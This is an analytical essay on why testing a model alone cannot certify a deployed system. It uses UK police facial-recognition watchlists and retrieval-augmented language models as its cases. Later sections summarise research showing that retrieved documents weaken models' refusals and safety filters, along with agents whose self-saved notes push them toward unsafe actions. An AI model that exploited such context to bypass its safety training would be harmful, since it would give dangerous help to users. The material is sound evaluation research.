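The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has gone further than the courts. In a March 2026 blog post, it called for routine tests for bias, including bias from watchlist composition, and warned that without them there was "a real risk of unfairness". The post creates no new duty, but the ICO enforces data protection law, so a police force that never tests its lists should expect criticism. The ICO's audits also found that Essex Police had paused its live cameras on its own initiative after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

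In November 2026 the government announced a new law. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a legal code of practice for police, another for shops and other businesses, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. According to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the framework will also cover other public bodies.

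The announcement requires independent tests of "any technologies" for bias by age, sex or race, but it does not mention testing the watchlists. It also calls the new algorithm for searching stored images "without bias". That claim is too strong even for the model alone, since the laboratory found significant differences by age when it lowered the threshold.

The law is still some way off. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but noted that ministers had not yet put the bill before Parliament. He asked who would judge whether each use of the technology is acceptable and how the rules would be enforced against businesses.

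### Technical standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795. Part 1 distinguishes between testing an algorithm on stored data, testing with volunteers in a simulated setting, and testing in real use. It defines error rates for whole searches as well as single comparisons, and its 2006 edition included essentially the formula given earlier for how false matches increase as the database grows. Part 10, published in 2024, covers differences in performance between demographic groups. But a laboratory could follow the series carefully and still test with a database unlike any that police search.

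ISO/IEC 30137-1, a standard for biometrics in video surveillance, deals directly with the database, or gallery. Its scope includes guidance on the gallery's composition, namely choosing images of sufficient quality and relating the gallery's size to the performance required. This would help with blurred photographs and oversized lists, but the scope does not mention the mix of demographic groups.

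These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The planned British codes could make them binding. The codes could also require each operator to test its system with its own watchlist and publish the list's size and demographic mix, neither of which the standards require.

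## Can testing the model alone certify the deployed system?

When a laboratory tests a face matcher or a language model, it uses a database and settings it chose itself. Anyone who treats a good result as approval of the deployed system assumes that the model will do as well with the operator's database. Sometimes it will, but the laboratory's test can't show that.

### The argument

Let H(M, D, S, Q, U) be how often a system causes a particular harm, such as a false alert. M is the model, D is the reference database, and S is the settings, such as the threshold, the number of documents retrieved or the wording of the prompt. Q is the mix of queries, and U is what users do with the results.

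A model-only evaluation measures H for one test database, a few settings and one set of queries, usually without any users. To certify the deployed system, it would have to show that H stays below an acceptable limit for every database, setting, mix of queries and group of users the system might have. A single exception would disprove this, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found one when it judged the same live-camera algorithm, at the same threshold, "equitable" with a watchlist of 1,800 images and "not equitable" with one of 18,000.

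A laboratory that knows how errors grow with the size and mix of a watchlist could issue a narrower certificate. It could approve a matcher for lists of up to 2,000 images with a stated mix and threshold, much as a lift's certificate gives a maximum load. But someone would then have to check that the operator's list stays within those limits, which requires more than testing the model.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

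In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study the related problem of whether a system is fair if each of its parts is fair. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome.

One of their examples is a website with room for a single advert. Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show its advert to each 80% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the first visitor 70% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, because the first is much more likely to buy. Each advertiser treats the visitors fairly for its own purpose. But if the seller outbids the employer whenever both bid, the first visitor sees the job advert 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time and the second 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

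Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, there are fair ways of deciding each one that become unfair when the tasks compete for one slot, whatever rule settles the ties. As a remedy, they propose drawing one task by lottery, with the same odds for everyone, and consulting only that task's advertiser. If each task were equally likely to be drawn, both visitors would see the job advert 40% of the time, but the slot would stay empty more often.

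Dwork and Ilvento's theorem concerns competing decisions, not reference databases, so it proves nothing about watchlists by itself. But the composition formula already shows that fair parts can make an unfair whole there too. The reverse can also happen, which is more useful to know for databases. In the experiment by Drozdowski and colleagues, a gallery that was 75% male almost cancelled out a matcher's bias against women. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components alone cannot safely show whether a system is fair.

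### Would a good enough model make the database irrelevant?

A strong argument for testing only the model is that if a matcher never confuses two people, no gallery can produce a false match, however large or skewed it is. The best algorithms are getting close to this, and the Idemia product that British police plan to adopt perfectly separated correct from false matches in NPL's test.

A system that makes no errors in a test can still make many when searching a much bigger database. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the older Cognitec software, a threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches in 3,914 searches of about 180,000 images. If the true false-match rate per search were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,914. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.08%, so with 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about one search in 1,300.

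The Police National Database holds about 19 million images, roughly 106 times as many. If false matches increase in proportion, the upper limit becomes 0.08 false matches per search. At 25,000 searches a month, that is up to about 2,000 false matches.

This figure is a ceiling and not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The software compares each probe with every image, and nothing compensates for the larger gallery.
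- The threshold is 0.9. The police have not published theirs.
- The mix of people in the gallery and among the probes is the same as in the test.
- Police probes are as clear as the test photographs. They often aren't, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that accuracy is much lower with surveillance images.

The results at lower thresholds suggest that the true number is well below the ceiling. NPL measured a false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.2% at 0.85, a roughly 13-fold fall. Another fall of that size would bring the rate at 0.9 to about 0.015%, or around 400 false matches a month in the full database. But a small percentage can be misleading. At 0.85 the software found 97.4% of the people on file, but its 0.2% false positive rate would rise to about one false match for every five searches if it searched 19 million images.

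But the 3,914 searches used pictures of only 401 people, or about ten searches each. If one picture of someone resembles a stranger, another picture of the same person probably does too, so repeated searches provide less information than searches for new people. At the 0.8 threshold, NPL's reported standard error is about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, so the test provides only about as much information as 1,000 independent searches. If that also holds at 0.9, the ceiling rises to about 7,500 false matches a month. Counting each person only once would raise it to nearly 20,000.

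Even for false matches alone, testing with the actual database is far more efficient than doing more tests of the same kind. To show with 95% confidence that the national system produces no more than one false match a month, NPL would need nearly eight million independent searches of its test gallery without an error. It would need only about 75,000 searches of the real database, because each one involves 106 times as many comparisons.

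Better matching also does nothing about a false record, such as Danielle Horan's, or a missing one.

Similarly, a capable language model won't necessarily recognise bad documents. As described earlier, even the best models can't reliably recognise outdated ones. Documents can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Retrieval can undo safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and mostly test this without giving the model any documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested whether the results hold when the model is given retrieved documents, as in RAG. The researchers asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first on their own and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate model classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

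With retrieval, eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a harmful answer to the question, so dangerous information in Wikipedia seems unlikely to fully explain the increase. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
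|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The last two columns cover different questions, which may account for some of the difference between them. The rise with harmless documents is harder to dismiss. For Llama 3 8B, about 82% of the unsafe answers came after harmless documents.

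An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. Sometimes it added dangerous details from its own training, although its instructions were to use only the documents. They found that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and they suspect that safety training on questions without documents doesn't fully carry over to summarising sources.

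Gemma was less resistant than it appeared. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it seems to have been poor at using documents rather than good at judging requests.

Testing without documents can also exaggerate a danger. Researchers used an automated method to write prompts that made Llama 3 8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of these prompts stopped working once the model received documents.

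*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, compared each of five smaller models on its own with versions that could run their own searches of Wikipedia or the web. These are the refusal rates for one of the paper's two sets of harmful requests, with margins of error between 6 and 12 percentage points.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web |
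|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 57% |

Instructions to consider ethics and safety helped some models but not others. With web search, they raised Gemma's refusal rate to 79% but left Mistral's at 55%. On 250 harmless requests, Llama's safety score was about the same with and without web search, so an operator who tested only harmless requests would not notice the problem.

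Yu and colleagues argue that the presence of retrieved text causes the decline, largely regardless of what the text is. They found that a single document produced most of the effect, and that more accurate retrieval neither removed the problem nor made it worse. But they did not test deliberately irrelevant documents, and two 2026 studies that included them point to a different explanation.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one. Even relevant pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. Such pages also raised the scores of all six closed models in the study, though by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini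 and a Claude Sonnet model. The largest rise was 0.61, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The order mattered too. When the open models fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, the average fell from 2.66 to 2.44. So the same model with the same document can be more or less safe depending on how a developer connects them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, only partly replicated the Bloomberg result. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

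- no documents
- documents that included the answer
- documents on the same subject without the answer
- random harmless documents.

All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random. With documents on the same subject, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers clearly more often than it did without documents, and Phi-4 slightly more often. The other three models gave them no more often than without documents.

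The evidence is therefore strong that a document containing a dangerous answer makes a model more likely to give that answer, and that extra text alone does not. Whether harmless but relevant documents weaken refusals seems to depend on the model. Some of the disagreement may also come from the definition of "harmless". An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two classifiers agreed, so some of their harmless documents may have contained part of an answer.

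Most of the models in these studies are small or more than a year old, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that good safety training can remain largely effective when a model is given retrieved documents, but an operator would have to test the model with documents to find out whether it has.

Developers can also fix much of the problem by training the model differently. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a training method that rewards safe searches as well as safe and useful answers. The method cut harmful outputs by more than 90% compared with a search agent trained only to be useful. However, testing the model without retrieval would not have revealed how much it needed this training.

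Separate safety filters have the same weakness. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts from filters that check users' requests and 8.4% of those from filters that check answers. Most of the changes were from right to wrong.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, offer a mathematical guarantee for a complete RAG system. It works as follows:

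1. The operator chooses a risk score between 0 and 1 for each answer. In the experiments, this was one minus a measure of how closely the answer's wording matched a reference answer.
2. The operator fixes the configuration, such as how many examples the system retrieves for each question.
3. The system answers a sample of questions that have reference answers, and the operator averages the scores.
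4. A formula adds a margin for the chance that the sample was unusually easy.

The result is an upper limit on the average risk for new questions. If the average score in the sample is 0.10 and the operator wants 90% confidence, the limit is about 0.17 with 100 sample questions and 0.12 with 1,000.

This limit requires no assumptions about how good the retriever is, but it does require future questions to resemble the sample. Kang and colleagues relax this condition with a second formula, which gives a higher limit that holds if the new questions and answers differ from the sample by no more than a stated amount. They measure the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and in their experiments the limit remained informative up to about 0.2. An operator would have to guess how far users' questions might drift.

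They also prove that retrieval is likely to lower the limit, but this proof needs much stronger assumptions. The retriever must consistently distinguish relevant from irrelevant examples better than chance, and the knowledge base must contain enough examples of every kind of answer. The proof also treats the language model as a transformer (the usual design for such models) with a single layer, whereas real ones have dozens. This result does not contradict the Bloomberg study, because it concerns mismatches with a reference answer, while that study concerns harmful answers.

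C-RAG's guarantee is useful, but it limits only an average, so answers about one group or subject could be far worse. A system that repeats outdated reference answers still gets a good score. The guarantee also applies only to a particular knowledge base. Its formula for drift covers changes in the questions and reference answers but not in the documents, so an operator who replaces the documents has to repeat the measurement. In effect, C-RAG puts a rigorous margin of error on a system evaluation but can't replace the evaluation.

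### What model tests are good for

Model tests allow fair comparisons, because every product is tested on the same images or questions. NPL could reuse its 2022 pictures and video for four products, which would be impossible with watchlists that police delete within a day. Model tests also take little effort to repeat. The Cognitec software processed NPL's searches in batches, with no officer involved.

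Above all, a model test can isolate a fault that repairing the database would not fix, such as Cognitec's high false positive rate for Black women. A gallery with few Black women might hide this fault, but adding more would expose it.

The results of testing a model alone are also a fair guide to which model to buy. An and colleagues found that adding retrieval mostly preserved the ranking of models from safest to least safe. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a serious exception. Of the five models they tested, Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer.

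An operator can't rely on the database to cancel out a model's faults, so a bad result in a model test is usually enough to reject the model. If the result is good, the next step is to test the deployed system.

### A system evaluation, step by step

A full evaluation has six steps. The first two examine the database, the next two test the system, and the last two continue for as long as the system is in use.

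| Step | What it can detect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit entries | False, outdated, planted or unlawfully kept records, and missing ones | The operator, or an auditor who can see the evidence behind each record |
| Measure composition | A database that is too large or skewed towards some groups, views or sources | The operator, or anyone if the operator publishes the counts |
| Swap databases and keep the model fixed | How much of the harm comes from the database | The operator with the vendor's software; researchers, for open models and public collections |
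| Run known probes | False matches, missed matches, outdated answers, lost refusals and careless human review | The operator, or a laboratory it invites |
| Repeat after updates | Faults that new records, models or settings introduce | The operator |
| Monitor outcomes | Wrongful stops, bad decisions and problems nobody thought to test | The operator, and regulators or courts that can demand its logs |

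An audit has to look for both false entries and missing ones. The auditor can find false entries by checking a random sample against outside evidence, such as a shop's till records or the result of a court case. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start outside the database, for example with recent convictions or questions customers have asked, and check whether the database covers them.

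The samples need not be large. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all correct, the share of false entries is below 1% with 95% confidence, though a list of 10,000 people could still wrongly include nearly 100. California's auditors found that 13 of the 100 people they checked should not have been in the state's gang database. If those 100 were a random sample, the share of people wrongly included in the whole database was probably between 7% and 21%.

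Measuring composition means counting people as well as images, and recording the mix of queries. For documents, it is useful to count dates, original sources and, on disputed questions, viewpoints. The police would have to count a live watchlist before deleting it. Testers can then use the formula for false matches to predict which groups face the highest risk, and concentrate the tests on them.

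The evaluator isolates the effect of the database by running the same queries through the same model twice, once with the real database and once with a balanced one of the same size. Any difference in the results comes from the mix of records. Changing only the database's size shows the effect of size. For language models, the four conditions Indira Saravanan and Fraser used are a good template. They gave the documents directly to the model, so an operator would also need to run the questions through its own retriever. Repeating the tests with a second model shows whether buying a better one would help.

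Known probes are queries whose correct answers the evaluator already knows. They might be photographs of volunteers who are not on the watchlist, questions whose answers changed last month, or requests that the system should refuse. They should be as difficult as real queries, which for the police include blurred images. An evaluator can also slip known false candidates into the results that staff review and count how many the staff accept. This is the only step that directly measures human review before anyone is harmed.

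Probes alone cannot establish very low error rates. The College of Policing's guideline is that fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by should set off a false alert. To show that a system meets it, an evaluator would need about 3,000 different people to pass the cameras without a false alert. Showing this separately for Black women would take about 3,000 Black women. NPL had 401 volunteers in total. Evaluators will therefore have to combine probes with calculations like NPL's, and check the calculations against what happens in use.

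Updates are a problem because some databases change every day. An operator could rerun a short, fixed set of probes after each change, and repeat the full evaluation when it replaces the model, changes the threshold or adds more than a certain number of records. The operator can't assume that a person makes every change, because some AI agents alter their own reference databases as they work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that save notes on completed tasks and retrieve them for later ones. Notes that were harmless in themselves sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, because they encouraged the agent to act.

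Monitoring requires the operator to record every alert or answer that leads to action, whether it was right, and what staff did next. The Federation of American Scientists recommends auditing system outputs as well as data. Even good logs will be incomplete, since nobody reports a match that the system missed. Rite Aid's logs were worse, because staff left most outcomes blank.

The hardest part of testing a deployed system is getting access to it. A vendor can test its model but usually can't see the customer's database. The operator has the database and the logs, but it also has an interest in a favourable result. Academic researchers generally have neither the database nor the logs. An outside evaluator therefore needs either the operator's permission or legal powers. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that Britain's data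 protection regulator has called on police to follow its recommendations, but these only help if the police act on them. The independent watchdog that the Home Office has promised could carry out or commission all six steps if the new law lets it see watchlists, the evidence behind the entries and the records of what officers did. If it receives only laboratory reports on the algorithm, it can check little more than the model.
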